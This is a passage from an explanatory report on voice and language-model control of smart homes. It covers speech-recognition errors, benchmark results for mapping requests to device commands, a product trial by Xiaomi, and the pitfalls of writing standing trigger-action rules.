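| Children | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |

Human listeners had an error rate of about 4.7% on the benchmark, so most of the speech was intelligible. A developer who tests only in English would conclude that the problems with age and accent are nearly solved. One who tests with artificial voices would also miss how poorly the system recognizes children, because the large Whisper model had an error rate of 3.7% on synthetic child speech and 21.7% on real children saying the same sentences.

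The older English speakers were aged 50 and over, but age itself seems to matter less than illness. Cohn and colleagues used two smaller versions of Whisper, which run on a laptop, to transcribe recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Alexa. Error rates were significantly higher for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, but not for people with mild impairment. The gap was widest for device commands, such as turning on a bedroom light. It was narrower with the larger version of Whisper, which is some reason to expect that better recognisers will help.

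Motor disorders that slur or slow speech, known as dysarthria, cause much greater difficulty, so spoken control works worst for many of the people who most need it. Earlier studies cited in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) often found word error rates above 30% for moderate dysarthria and above 60% for severe cases. Up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy have dysarthria, according to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026).

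### Words nobody said

Short commands are hard to recognise, whoever speaks them. Tay and colleagues measured error rates between 38.7% and 73.9% on English utterances of fewer than six words. A one-word command such as "stop" has very little sound and no neighbouring words to help a recogniser identify it. In Hewitt's tests, the large Whisper model transcribed one recording of the single word "porch" as 55 words about security cameras and interviews.

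The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio contains little information, the model produces text that was common in its training. If the microphone cuts off too early, a recogniser may complete the sentence in the same way, and Tay and colleagues point out that whether the transcript reads "delete" or "delete all" then depends on a guess.

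Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. According to Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. They were more common in the transcripts of speakers who paused longer.

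Later tests used sound without speech. Barański and colleagues (2025) found that the large Whisper model produced text for 40.3% of such clips, a figure quoted in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Zolkepli got words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97% of 600 clips of music. The figures differ partly because researchers used different clips and partly because they counted output differently. For example, counting a lone full stop as output raises the room-noise figure to 100%. A wake word and a speech detector keep most such sound away from a home assistant's recogniser, so the rate in homes should be much lower. They offer less protection when the speaker pauses mid-command. When Tay and colleagues inserted three to five bursts of noise, each under half a second, into conversational English, the average error rate rose from 19.9%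 to 87.6%.

Training a recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech, a trade-off similar to the one for wake words. One version of Whisper retrained for Malay wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of the phrases spoken in other clips, while the original recovered 69.8%. Zolkepli addressed this by training on both clips without speech and clips in which stock phrases such as "thank you for watching" were actually spoken. His best version wrote words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, but it still wrote words on nearly half of a set of real recordings without a voice.

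### How context repairs a word, or invents a command

A language model that receives the transcript can correct some of these errors. In one of Hewitt's recordings, "lower the air quality in my attics" was transcribed as "loan the air quality in my attics". "Loan" makes no sense there, and an assistant that knows which functions the home offers can work out the intended verb. Hewitt expects a language model to resolve many errors of this kind.

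Context gives no such help when "unmute" is transcribed as "mute", since both are sensible commands. The state of the home might help, because a request to mute a television that is already silent should raise suspicion. A harder error to resolve is "design" for "disarm", which the large Whisper model made 12 times. A language model given "design the house alarm" has to guess whether to switch the alarm off or set it, and its reply may not show that it guessed. Hewitt's validator for control outputs cannot detect which of two permitted commands the user spoke, but reading the command back would give an attentive user a chance to object.

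A language model that can pick out "make the downstairs bright" from a transcript full of television dialogue can also mistake the dialogue for a command when nobody has given one. If a character complains that the room is freezing, the model may turn up the heating. The risk of error is greater when the transcript keeps only the recogniser's first choice, because it leaves out other words that were almost as likely. Developers can include the alternatives with their scores and have the assistant ask the user when they lead to different actions. Some newer systems skip the transcript and work directly from sound. Tay and colleagues argue for keeping it, since people can inspect a transcript and may find it harder to trace an error without one.

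### Whose request was it?

Ordinary speech recognition transcribes words without identifying who said them. Hewitt suggests following only the voice that spoke the wake word, which would exclude much of the speech from a television. *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser built to transcribe one target speaker and return nothing for anyone else. Its developers measure how often it correctly ignores other voices and how often it wrongly ignores the target, so the household again has to choose between picking up other voices and missing requests. A person whose voice changes with a cold, or with illness over several years, may have requests missed more often.

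Recognizing a speaker's voice also doesn't settle what that person should be allowed to do. A system may hear a six-year-old perfectly when she asks it to unlock the front door, but her parents may not want it to respond. It is also more likely to mishear her than to mishear them. But a system that accepts only enrolled voices will not turn on the bathroom light for a visitor. It makes more sense to set the requirement by the action, so that anyone can control a lamp by voice but only a known adult can operate the lock or the oven. Visitors should still have a wall switch for the light.

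## Choosing the device, the scope and the setting

An assistant that hears a command correctly still has to decide which devices to operate, how many of them, and what values to set. People seldom specify all three. "Turn off the lights" leaves out which lights, and "make the bedroom cozy" leaves out both the device and the value.

### From a sentence to a call

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the user's sentence and a list of the devices in each room, with each device's current state, its functions and the values those functions accept. The model returns a room, a device and a function, for example `master_bedroom.light.set_brightness(50)`. If the home can't do what the user asked, the correct output is `error_input`.

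The description of the home can take up far more of the model's input than the request does. *MiCU* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that interprets commands in the app for Xiaomi's household devices. The description of the user's home averaged 353 tokens (words or pieces of words), and details of what each device can do accounted for 94% of them. This description grows with every device the household buys, so some assistants start with only the names of rooms and devices and look up the rest as needed.

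*SMH-Bench* gives an example of this kind of lookup. The user asks the assistant to turn on every kitchen light that is off and set it to 70%. The assistant searches the kitchen for lights and finds three lamps and a fan with a built-in light. It looks up each device's state and functions and finds that all four lights are off. The lamps accept a plain `turn_on`, but the fan-light has separate functions for the fan and the light, so its light needs `light.turn_on`. The assistant then makes eight calls, two for each device, and tells the user it has finished.

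If the search had returned only the three lamps, the fan-light would have stayed dark and the assistant would still have reported success. A mistake later in the process can be easier to catch. In another task, a model chose the right water heater and the right function but supplied only one of the three values the function needed. The simulated home rejected the call, so there was no hot water, but the system had a record of the failure.

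### Wrong device, wrong scope, wrong value

Lights are easy to confuse because a home has many of them. Han and colleagues' model picked the right device for 96.8% of requests overall but for 89.8% of those about lights, a gap the researchers attribute to similar devices in the same home. They sorted 100 of the model's failures with lights and found that most were errors of priority between devices. For example, a bedroom may contain a ceiling light, two bedside lamps and a light strip behind the wardrobe. All of them match "the light", but someone who says it on entering the room probably means the ceiling light. A device list doesn't record such habits, which differ between households.

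An assistant can choose the right type of device and still act on too many or too few of them. "The lights" may mean the lamps in this room, on this floor or in the whole house. *SMH-Bench* instructs every model it tests not to apply a request to all devices of a type unless the user says something like "all" or "whole home". This is a good default because turning off too many lights is worse than turning off too few. A user in the living room can ask again if too few go off, but won't know if somebody on the cellar stairs has been left in the dark.

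Users can also set the scope with a condition. One request in *SMH-Bench* is to turn off the lights in every room except those where sensors detect activity. An assistant that follows this request exactly could still turn off the light while someone is reading, because a motion sensor may not detect a person sitting still.

A word like "cozy" gives no number, so the model has to choose one. It will usually choose a plausible one, perhaps warm light at 30%, but a user who wanted to read will find that too dim. Some requests sound precise but aren't meant literally. Han and colleagues give the example "set the bedroom desk lamp to Bright mode". The lamp has no such mode, and the user wants it brighter. A system that looks for a mode with that name will find nothing, or may find one on a different lamp.

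A request can be ambiguous even when it includes a number. In an example from *HomeBench*, a media player is at volume 28 and the user asks the assistant to lower it by 3 percent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, set it to 20. The answer key gives 25, which is correct if "3 percent" means three points on the scale, but three percent of 28 is less than one point.

### Words left out

People tend not to repeat what they have just said. In one *SMH-Bench* dialogue, the user turns on a cooling unit in the entertainment room and then says "Turn on the speaker too", which should mean the speaker in that room. In another, the user plays something on a smart screen and then asks for a fan-light on a balcony, and nothing from the first request should carry over. The assistant has to work out how much of the old request still applies to each new one. If a woman in bed sets the study to 19 degrees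 and then says "and turn off the lamp", an assistant that carries over the room will turn off the lamp in the study instead of the one beside her.

Corrections add another difficulty, because the assistant may have to undo an earlier action. In one task, the assistant has changed the direction of a fan in the secondary bedroom, and the user tells it to leave that room alone and turn on the fan in the boy's room. To pass, it must turn on the second fan and restore the first fan's direction. An assistant that only turned on the second fan would seem to have obeyed but would leave the unwanted change in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 88.5% of the tasks that depended on earlier turns, and GPT-5.4 passed 86.5%.

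People also shorten their commands over weeks, as they do with anyone they talk to often. To study this, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated dialogues with four levels of shortening in *PEC-Home* and recorded how often commands at each level still named the room, device and operation. Two members of a household may expect different things from the same short phrase, and one person's preference may change over time or with conditions in the home.

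The models that Shan and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, struggled to carry out shortened commands on their own. Tools for storing and retrieving past dialogue did not make the models as accurate as they were with complete commands. Poor test data probably doesn't explain the gap, since three researchers checked 200 of the dialogues and found that 94.5% of the commands met their standards.

A stored history can itself mislead the assistant. If a man says "bedroom, the usual" every night in December, the assistant learns to set the heating to 21 degrees. In June the same words may mean he wants the fan. His wife may never have wanted 21 degrees. An assistant that can't tell their voices apart has no good way to choose between their preferences, however much history it stores.

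### Requests the home cannot meet

To test how models respond to impossible requests, Li and colleagues built 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and generated more than 170,000 instructions. Some were valid, some were impossible, and some mixed the two, with up to ten operations in a single instruction. In one, the user asks to set the storage room's air purifier to strong mode. The room has no air purifier, but GPT-4o wrote a command for one anyway.

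The table gives GPT-4o's results with no examples in its prompt and with four. An instruction counts towards Success only if the model gets every operation right, so five correct operations out of six score zero. F1 gives partial credit. It is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's operations that were correct and recall R is the share of the required operations that it produced.

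| Instruction | Number tested | Success, no examples | Success, four examples | F1, no examples | F1, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 6,187 | 46.7% | 74.3% | 46.8 | 74.3 |
| Invalid, one device | 6,765 | 79.1% | 87.1% | 78.9 | 87.1 |
| Valid, several devices | 245 | 13.9% | 45.7% | 26.7 | 71.5 |
| Invalid, several devices | 97 | 0.0% | 61.9% | 55.2 | 81.2 |
| Mixed, several devices | 4,072 | 2.1% | 23.4% | 28.4 | 79.0 |

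An all-or-nothing success rate falls quickly as instructions get longer. If a model gets each operation right 86% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets six in a row right about 40% of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). The mixed instructions averaged 6.2 operations, and OpenAI's o3-mini had the best success rate on them, 38.5% with four examples, with an F1 of 85.6. This low success rate is about what one would expect from a model that handles most single operations well.

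Whether partial credit is fair depends on what the model got wrong. Someone leaving the house may ask an assistant to turn off the lights, turn down the heating and lock the front door. If it misses one lamp, it has still done most of the job, but if it leaves the door unlocked, it has failed at the most important part. Neither measure distinguishes between these two errors.

The invalid instructions for several devices averaged only 2.3 operations, so length does not explain the 0.0% success rate. GPT-4o had correctly rejected 79% of the invalid single requests, and its F1 of 55 means that it got many operations right here too. A model that gave one error for the whole instruction, instead of one for each operation, would have similar scores, with 0% success and an F1 of about 61. We can't tell from the scores whether GPT-4o did this. If it did, a user would have been happy with the answer,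 and the four examples mainly taught the model how to format it. The 0.0% is also based on only 97 instructions, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4o could not recognise impossible requests.

On single devices, GPT-4o without examples did far better on invalid requests than on valid ones, partly because it rejected some requests that it could have carried out. When a user asked for the bedroom light at 50%, for example, it returned an error because the light was off. Some of its other errors would hardly have mattered to a user. In about a third of the cases that Li and colleagues analysed, the output broke the required format, for instance by putting quotation marks around the name of a heating mode.

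Li and colleagues also tried to shorten the input by giving a model only information about the rooms that seemed relevant to the request. The search often picked the wrong rooms. The model did worse on valid requests but better on invalid ones, since a model without information about a device is more likely to report it missing. A high score for rejecting impossible requests may therefore mean only that the assistant lacks information about the home.

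These models are now old, but in *SimuHome*, Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in a newer one, GPT-5.1. For each of six types of request, they wrote 50 cases that the home could meet and 50 that it could not. GPT-5.1 correctly handled 92% of the impossible cases in which the user gave an explicit command, such as one for a device the room didn't have, but 50% of those in which the user only hinted at a need. A hint such as "It feels sticky in here" doesn't name a device, as a command for a dehumidifier would, so the model has to work out what would help, find that the room has nothing suitable or that the right device is already running at full power, and then tell the user.

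The older GPT-4.1 often identified the problem but acted anyway. In one case, when the user wanted the kitchen warmer, it ran the heat pump in the living room instead of telling the user that the kitchen had none. Like the thermostat calls in Masood and colleagues' trial, this command would pass a check against the list of installed devices.

### Larger homes

*SMH-Bench*, which appeared in June 2026, covers more kinds of request in homes of very different sizes. Half of its 1,100 tasks are in simple homes, with an average of five or six devices, and 30% are in medium homes with about 35. The rest are in a single complex home with 31 rooms and 135 devices. Its developers tested 13 models in two ways. In the first, the model received a full description of the home and had to answer in one go. In the second, it started with a list of rooms and devices and looked up their states and functions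 step by step.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average score, 85.2% when it worked step by step and 83.5% when it answered in one go. These scores reflect the state of the art in the first half of 2026, and newer models have appeared since. The table compares Gemini with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, when both worked step by step.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, simple homes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, complex home | DeepSeek-V3.2, simple homes | DeepSeek-V3.2, complex home |
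|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 96.0% | 93.3% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| Several devices or a condition | 95.2% | 74.0% | 80.8% | 14.0% |
| Ambiguous request | 98.7% | 83.3% | 98.7% | 63.3% |
| Depends on earlier turns | 93.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| Depends on a stored preference | 78.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Question about the home | 94.0% | 70.0% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| All tasks, including standing rules | 90.2% | 78.6% | 85.6% | 57.7% |

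Both models could still find and operate one named device among 135, but they did much worse when they had to select a set, as in "set all lights whose brightness is above 80% to 40%". In a small flat this may mean checking two lamps. In the complex home the model has to find and check every light, change those that qualify and leave the rest alone, and a single omission fails the task. Gemini's score fell slightly more on questions about the home, but the complex home has only 20 of these, so each is worth five percentage points. It also has only 20 tasks on stored preferences, which may explain why both models scored higher on them there than in simple homes. The complex home is also just one house, so its particular layout may explain some of the overall drop.

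Having to look things up sometimes lowered a model's score. On the tasks with several devices in the complex home, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 32.0% when it had the full description and 14.0% when it had to look things up itself. Excessive tool calls accounted for more than a quarter of its errors in the step-by-step setting. In one task, the user wanted a reception room to feel warm and welcoming. The model found four lights, used six more calls to inspect devices, and had adjusted only one light when it exceeded its limit of ten calls. It never got to the air conditioning or the music, though nothing suggests that it misunderstood the request.

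Working step by step helped most clearly with ambiguous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 92 of the 150 tasks (61.3%) when it answered in one go and 137 (91.3%) when it worked step by step. *SMH-Bench* attributes the gain to the chance to clarify uncertainties along the way. But the model had instructions in both settings to ask a question if a request had several reasonable readings, so permission to ask can't account for the difference. A lack of information can't account for it either, since the one-shot version had the fuller description of the home. Inspecting the devices one at a time may have helped the model notice choices that were obscured in a long list.

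Some of the gain may also have come from the output format. Claude had to write its one-shot answers as structured data, and 58 of its errors across all tasks were failed requests or answers the test program couldn't read. In the step-by-step setting, it could reply in plain sentences. The kind of mistake made in one-shot answers also differed by model, with Claude acting 46 times when it should have asked and GPT-5.4 asking 60 times when it should have acted.

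### What simulated homes leave out

GPT-5 wrote the requests in *SMH-Bench*. Given a description of a simulated home and a template for a type of task, it produced a user's sentence and a reference answer. The simulator then checked that the answer worked, and people reviewed the tasks. This method produces many test cases with definite answers, but it bases the requests on the device list rather than on what prompts a person at home to ask, such as being cold or unable to see the page. Few people know that a lamp is at 80% brightness, let alone phrase a request around it. People also choose different words for the same thing, as Furnas and colleagues found in the 1980s, and a single model acting as every user may produce much less variety. *HomeBench* and *SimuHome* also used OpenAI models to draft their requests.

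GPT-5 also judged whether the tested models' questions and answers were appropriate. Human reviewers agreed with it on 98% of 200 sampled cases, which suggests the judging was reliable but doesn't show whether the requests were natural.

Vague requests are harder to score fairly. In *SMH-Bench*, the expected response to "The room is too dark" is to set two lights to 80% and open a curtain fully. The expected response to "I am going to rest for a while" is to play light music, though many people would rather have the lights dimmed. An assistant can pass by asking what the user wants, but a sensible guess fails if it doesn't match the expected response. The test for ambiguous requests therefore rewards asking even when a real user might prefer the assistant to act.

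*SimuHome* has the opposite problem. It accepts any response to a vague request that changes the room in the right direction, so several different actions count as correct. But if a person said the room was a bit dim, turning every lamp to full brightness would also pass.

Timing can affect the scores too. GPT-4.1 handled 44% of the vague requests that the home could meet. It tended to make lights fade in over two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes, and the test measured brightness straight after the command. When Seo and colleagues allowed a three-second delay, the score rose to 62%, because nine of the 28 failures were lights that hadn't finished coming on.

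Simulators also give the model an accurate description of the home. In a real home, somebody may have moved the lamp without renaming it, and devices of different brands may use different commands for the same function, a difference that Li and colleagues left out. And the tests count every failure equally, whether the assistant sets the wrong volume or unlocks the wrong door, so an average of 85% is a poor guide to how much damage the other 15% would do.

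### Results from a working product

Xiaomi tested its language model with real customers by sending it half of the traffic in the company's home app for one week. The other half went to the older system, which matched the names of devices, rooms and functions by fixed rules. Users, who could see the results of their own requests, manually corrected 4.16% of the older system's actions and 2.59% of the language model's, a rate more than a third lower.

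Counting corrections misses some errors, though. Someone who doesn't notice that the lights went off in the wrong room won't correct the mistake, and someone who gives up and uses the wall switch may not be counted. Xiaomi therefore also asked annotators to judge 570 complex sessions from each system, mostly involving common devices such as lights and air conditioners. The annotators judged that the older system had understood the user in 47.1% of these sessions and the language model in 78.3%, so the language model still seems to have misunderstood more than one in five. The annotators had to infer the user's intent from the record, which is easier for "Bright mode" than for "cozy".

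Xiaomi's model is small, with 4 billion parameters, and gets most of its accuracy from training on the company's own data. On 9,000 requests from user logs, it was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the model it started from and 74.6% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Part of its lead comes from having learned Xiaomi's devices and rules from thousands of examples, while the other models had only a written guide and a few samples.

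The company tested its own product, and it compared the model with a rule-based system that had obvious weaknesses. The results don't show how well Alexa+ or Google's counterpart, Gemini for Home, works in practice, because those assistants use different models and run in different homes.

The need to respond quickly limits how much checking a product can do. Xiaomi's model responds in 0.17 seconds on average. In *SimuHome*, GPT-5.1 took an average of 109 seconds to handle a vague request, including the time to inspect the home and operate the devices, and GPT-4.1 took 24. GPT-5.1 was right 80% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4.1, but 109 seconds is too long to wait for a hallway light to turn on.

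## Standing rules for the home

When someone asks an assistant to turn on the hallway light, they can usually see within seconds whether it worked. A standing rule acts whenever a certain time or condition arrives, which may be days after the user set it up, and the user may be asleep or at work. If the assistant misunderstood the user, nobody may be there to object, and the mistake can recur every day until somebody notices.

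*Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the system does exactly what the user told it to. Bob has one rule that locks the front door at 7 p.m. and another that unlocks it when he arrives home. When he comes home at 8 p.m., he may assume that the first rule will lock the door behind him. But that rule ran at 7 and won't run again until the next evening, so the door stays unlocked all night unless he locks it himself.

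### Events and states

Home systems usually store such instructions as trigger-action rules, in which a trigger sets off an action. Millions of people use the online service IFTTT ("if this then that") to make these rules. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of trigger. Events happen at one moment, such as the doorbell ringing or the temperature dropping below a limit, while states last for a while, such as rain or the hour between three and four o'clock. A system needs to know when to act, so a rule normally starts from an event. Some systems, including Home Assistant, also let users add states as conditions, in the form IF event WHILE state THEN action.

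Everyday English doesn't clearly distinguish events from states. "When it rains" can mean the moment the rain starts or the whole time it is falling. "While" suggests a lasting state, but "play the radio while I cook" leaves unclear whether the radio should stop afterwards. In a study of 85 non-programmers, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* found that people tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. But "when" may not help people distinguish events from states any better than "if" does, so an assistant can't infer much from a user's choice between "when" and "if".

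Actions also differ in how long they last. Sending an email finishes immediately, and a coffee machine stops by itself after a few minutes. Huang and Cakmak use the term "sustained action" for something like turning on a heater, which stays on until something turns it off.

### One sentence, three rules

Suppose a woman tells her assistant, "turn on the heater when it is cold and I am home", and they have already agreed that "cold" means below 5 degrees outdoors. The assistant could still write at least three different rules:

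- Arrival rule: IF I arrive home WHILE it is below 5 degrees THEN turn on the heater.
- Temperature rule: IF the temperature drops below 5 degrees WHILE I am home THEN turn on the heater.
- Hold rule: keep the heater on WHILE it is below 5 degrees and I am home, and off otherwise.

The hold rule consists of four trigger-action rules: the other two, one that turns the heater off when she leaves, and one that turns it off when the temperature rises to 5 degrees. The table covers a day that begins at midnight with her at home, the heater off and the air outside at 8 degrees.

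| Time | What happens | Arrival rule | Temperature rule | Hold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | It drops below 5 degrees while she is in bed | Off | On | On |
| 08:00 | She leaves for work | Off | On | Off |
| 11:00 | It warms up to 7 degrees | Off | On | Off |
| 16:00 | It drops below 5 degrees again | Off | On | Off |
| 18:00 | She comes home | On | On | On |
| 22:00 | It warms up to 6 degrees | On | On | Off |

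By midnight, the temperature rule has run the heater for 18 hours, including ten while she was out. The other two rules have run it for six hours each, but the arrival rule left her without heat at breakfast. If she turns the heater off by hand when she leaves at eight, the temperature rule won't work in the evening either, because the temperature dropped below 5 degrees at four, while she was out, and it has to rise before it can drop below 5 again.

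Her sentence doesn't mention turning the heater off, and neither the arrival rule nor the temperature rule ever turns it off. The hold rule does, but only because the assistant took "when" to mean "for as long as" and added two rules she hadn't asked for. Those rules may be wrong too, since they turn the heater off at eight o'clock, while her husband is still in the kitchen. Huang and Cakmak take a rule with two states to mean that the system acts once, as soon as both states are true. On that reading, the heater comes on at six in the morning and stays on.

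### How people read and write rules

Huang and Cakmak tested these distinctions on 60 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Just over half had never programmed. The participants read short rules and chose from a list when the action would start and when it would end. When the trigger was a single event, 75.8% of the answers were that the action would start as soon as the event occurred. When the trigger was a single state, only 36.7% were that it would start as soon as the state began.

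People mostly agreed about rules that combined an event with a state, with 85% of answers matching the logical reading. They disagreed about rules with two states, which is the form of the heater request. For a rule that acts if it is raining and the time is between three and four, 38% expected the action at any time while both were true, and 30% expected it as soon as both became true. They also disagreed about whether a rule's effect would last. When an event turned on the lights, 56% thought they would stay on, compared with 33% when a state did.

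People were still confused when they wrote the rules themselves. In a second study, 42 people created rules in an interface modelled on IFTTT. One task, which closely resembled the heater request, was to keep a thermostat off as much as possible but set it to 72°F (22°C) whenever the outside temperature was below 40°F (about 4°C). Thirty-three people wrote the rule to turn the heating on, but only six of them also wrote one to turn it off. The task explicitly said to keep the heating off as much as possible, so vague instructions can't explain the omission. Huang and Cakmak think people probably expected the heating to turn off by itself.

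The participants also had trouble with rules about arrivals. One rule turned on the lights if the user arrived home and the time was between 6 and 11 p.m. When asked what would happen if they arrived at 5 p.m., 57% correctly answered that the lights would stay off. The others expected the lights to come on at 6 p.m. or at some point during the evening. In another task, participants had to create a rule that sent them an email on days when they reached work by 9 a.m. Half of them combined "I arrive at work" with "it turns 9:00 am", which works only if they arrive at exactly 9:00.

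These were paid volunteers working on someone else's wishes, and Huang and Cakmak acknowledge that different wording could have changed the results. But a later experiment also found that people struggle to predict what rules will do. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, showed 153 people a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug. The bugs came from ten classes, covering the timing of rules, the order in which they run and mistaken expectations about them. For most classes, people were worse at predicting a rule's behaviour when it had a bug. Relying on users to read and approve a rule therefore tends to be less reliable when the rule is faulty.

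### Always, eventually and until

Engineers can state such requirements precisely in temporal logic, a notation for claims about how things change over time. It treats the history of a home as a sequence of moments, at each of which certain statements are true. Three of its operators correspond roughly to everyday words:

| Operator | Read as | True if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p is true now and at every later moment |
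| F p | eventually p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that |

The operators differ slightly in meaning from the everyday words. "The door will eventually lock" suggests that it will lock fairly soon, but F(locked) has no deadline, so a door that locks next year satisfies it. "The heater is on until I leave" suggests that the heater then goes off, which the formula with U does not require. That formula is also false if she never leaves, even if the heater runs the whole time. A weaker operator, W, doesn't require her to leave.

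One way to write the heater request is G((cold ∧ home) → heater on), meaning that at every moment, if it is cold and she is home, the heater is on. A heater that runs all year satisfies this formula. If she also wants the heater off whenever it is not cold or she is out, she needs G((cold ∧ home) ↔ heater on), where ↔ means "if and only if". Anyone writing the formula has to choose between the two arrows, and so decide whether the heater should go off.

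Few people at home could write either formula. In *Automated Generation of LTL Specifications For Smart Home IoT Using Natural Language*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues therefore use a program to generate the formulas from ordinary sentences. But the program must then choose the arrow, and the sentence may not show which one the user means.

### Stating the result instead of the rules

*AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) gives users menus instead. Users state a property, something that should always or never be true, and the software works out the rules. The team first asked 71 owners of smart devices to write ten such statements each. Nearly all the statements fitted one of seven templates, such as "[state] should always be active while [state]". Typical statements were that the refrigerator should always be on and that the stove should be off if nobody is home.

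If a user wants the window closed while it is raining, the obvious rule closes it when rain begins, but that rule does nothing if somebody opens the window during a shower. AutoTap translates the property into G(raining → window closed) and builds a model of every way the home can change from one state to another, including changes that existing rules cause. It then looks for changes that lead to a forbidden state, and for each one it adds a rule that immediately takes the home out of that state. Here it adds one rule that closes the window if it is open when rain begins, and another that closes it if somebody opens it in the rain.

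The window can still open on dry days, because AutoTap is designed to leave alone any behaviour that satisfies the property. If an existing rule causes the problem, AutoTap can narrow the conditions under which that rule runs. The guarantee holds only if devices respond at once and never fail, so it doesn't cover a jammed window motor. It also overrides the people in the house, so if someone opens the window in light rain to let out smoke, the window will close again.

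To test the idea, the team randomly assigned 78 people to write either rules or properties, and each person attempted seven of 14 tasks. In every task, a larger share of people succeeded with properties, though the difference was statistically significant in only five. Properties helped most when a complete solution needed several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on a curtain's drawstring, which lay on the floor when the curtain was open. This could happen when the vacuum started or when the curtain opened. Fewer than 5% of the people writing rules covered both cases, while over 55% of those writing properties solved the task.

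The tasks probably favoured properties, since the team based them on statements from its first study. AutoTap generated rules for 157 of 158 correct sets of properties and repaired 23 of 25 sets of rules that the researchers had deliberately broken.

AutoTap users must pick the right template, choose between "always" and "never", and distinguish events from states. A common mistake in the vacuum task was to state that an open curtain and a running vacuum should always occur together, which would start the vacuum whenever the curtain opened. McCall and colleagues later had 447 smart-home users try templates from AutoTap and a similar tool. Over 90% wrote a suitable property in some scenarios, but nobody did in others.

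Users must also think of everything they want. If the woman with the heater states only that it should always be on while it is cold and she is home, that is the formula with the single arrow, and AutoTap could leave the heater running without violating any property. She would need to add that it should never be on while she is out or the weather is mild. Perhaps more people would think of this when asked what must never happen than when asked for a rule, but the 2019 experiment did not test that separately.

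### Rules written by language models

A language model can write a rule directly from the user's sentence, without the templates. *SMH-Bench* includes 150 tasks of this kind, such as turning on the hallway and staircase lights at a given brightness when sensors in certain rooms detect motion. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on these tasks than on any other category in both settings, although it carried out at least 94% of simple commands. The table lists five of the 13 models and the share of standing-rule tasks each one passed.

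| Model | Answering in one go | Working step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.0% | 64.0% |

Looking up devices one at a time helped five of the 13 models with these tasks and hurt seven. Gemini solved ten fewer tasks, which could be partly chance, but GPT-5.4 solved 24 fewer. *SMH-Bench* attributes the losses to errors that build up over several steps.

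The scoring is strict. A time-triggered rule must run at the same times as the reference answer, and a state-triggered rule must run under exactly the same device states. A model that wrote the arrival rule for the heater would fail if the reference was the hold rule, even though the sentence allows both. Some failures are also unrelated to meaning. Across the whole test, DeepSeek's errors came most often from missing or malformed output fields, including rule conditions. Still, the best models wrote a wrong or unusable rule about three times in ten.

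People at home would probably leave more out of their requests than GPT-5 did when it wrote these, judging by how many of Huang and Cakmak's participants forgot to turn the heating off. A model could add the missing rule or ask about it, but the scores don't measure how often a model does either unprompted.

### Rules that conflict

Each new rule can interfere with existing ones. The simplest conflict is between two rules with the same trigger and opposite actions, such as one that locks a door and one that unlocks it. The result may depend on which command reaches the lock last. One rule can also trigger another. In an example from McCall and colleagues, one rule unlocks the door as the user nears home, and another turns off the security camera when the door is unlocked. The user may have meant the second rule for times when she is already indoors, but the camera stops recording before she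 arrives. If the last rule in such a chain triggers the first, the devices can switch back and forth indefinitely.

Software can find many of these patterns by comparing the rules. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes a tool that warns users of conflicts and simulates the rules step by step. AutoTap reports when no set of rules could satisfy all the properties a user asks for, for example when the user wants the window always open but never open while the air conditioner is on.

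But a warning for every suspicious pattern would soon become a nuisance. McCall and colleagues found that users did not necessarily object to the patterns that researchers consider faulty. For example, a family may want two rules that turn on the hall light, one for motion and one for the front door. The study's participants were best at repairing faulty rules when they had some information about the state of the home at the moment the rules would fail. A useful warning for Bob would be that he will come home at eight and the door will stay unlocked.

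Comparing commands to the same device misses conflicts between different devices. A heater and an air conditioner can each follow a sensible rule and still work against each other in the same room. A language model could check for such conflicts, since it has information about what both machines do. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of homes, some normal and some with faults such as this one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, judged 66.1% of cases correctly when the fault was visible at a single moment, and 57.8% when the model had to follow events over time. Newer models may do better, but these figures are too low to rely on a model as the only check.

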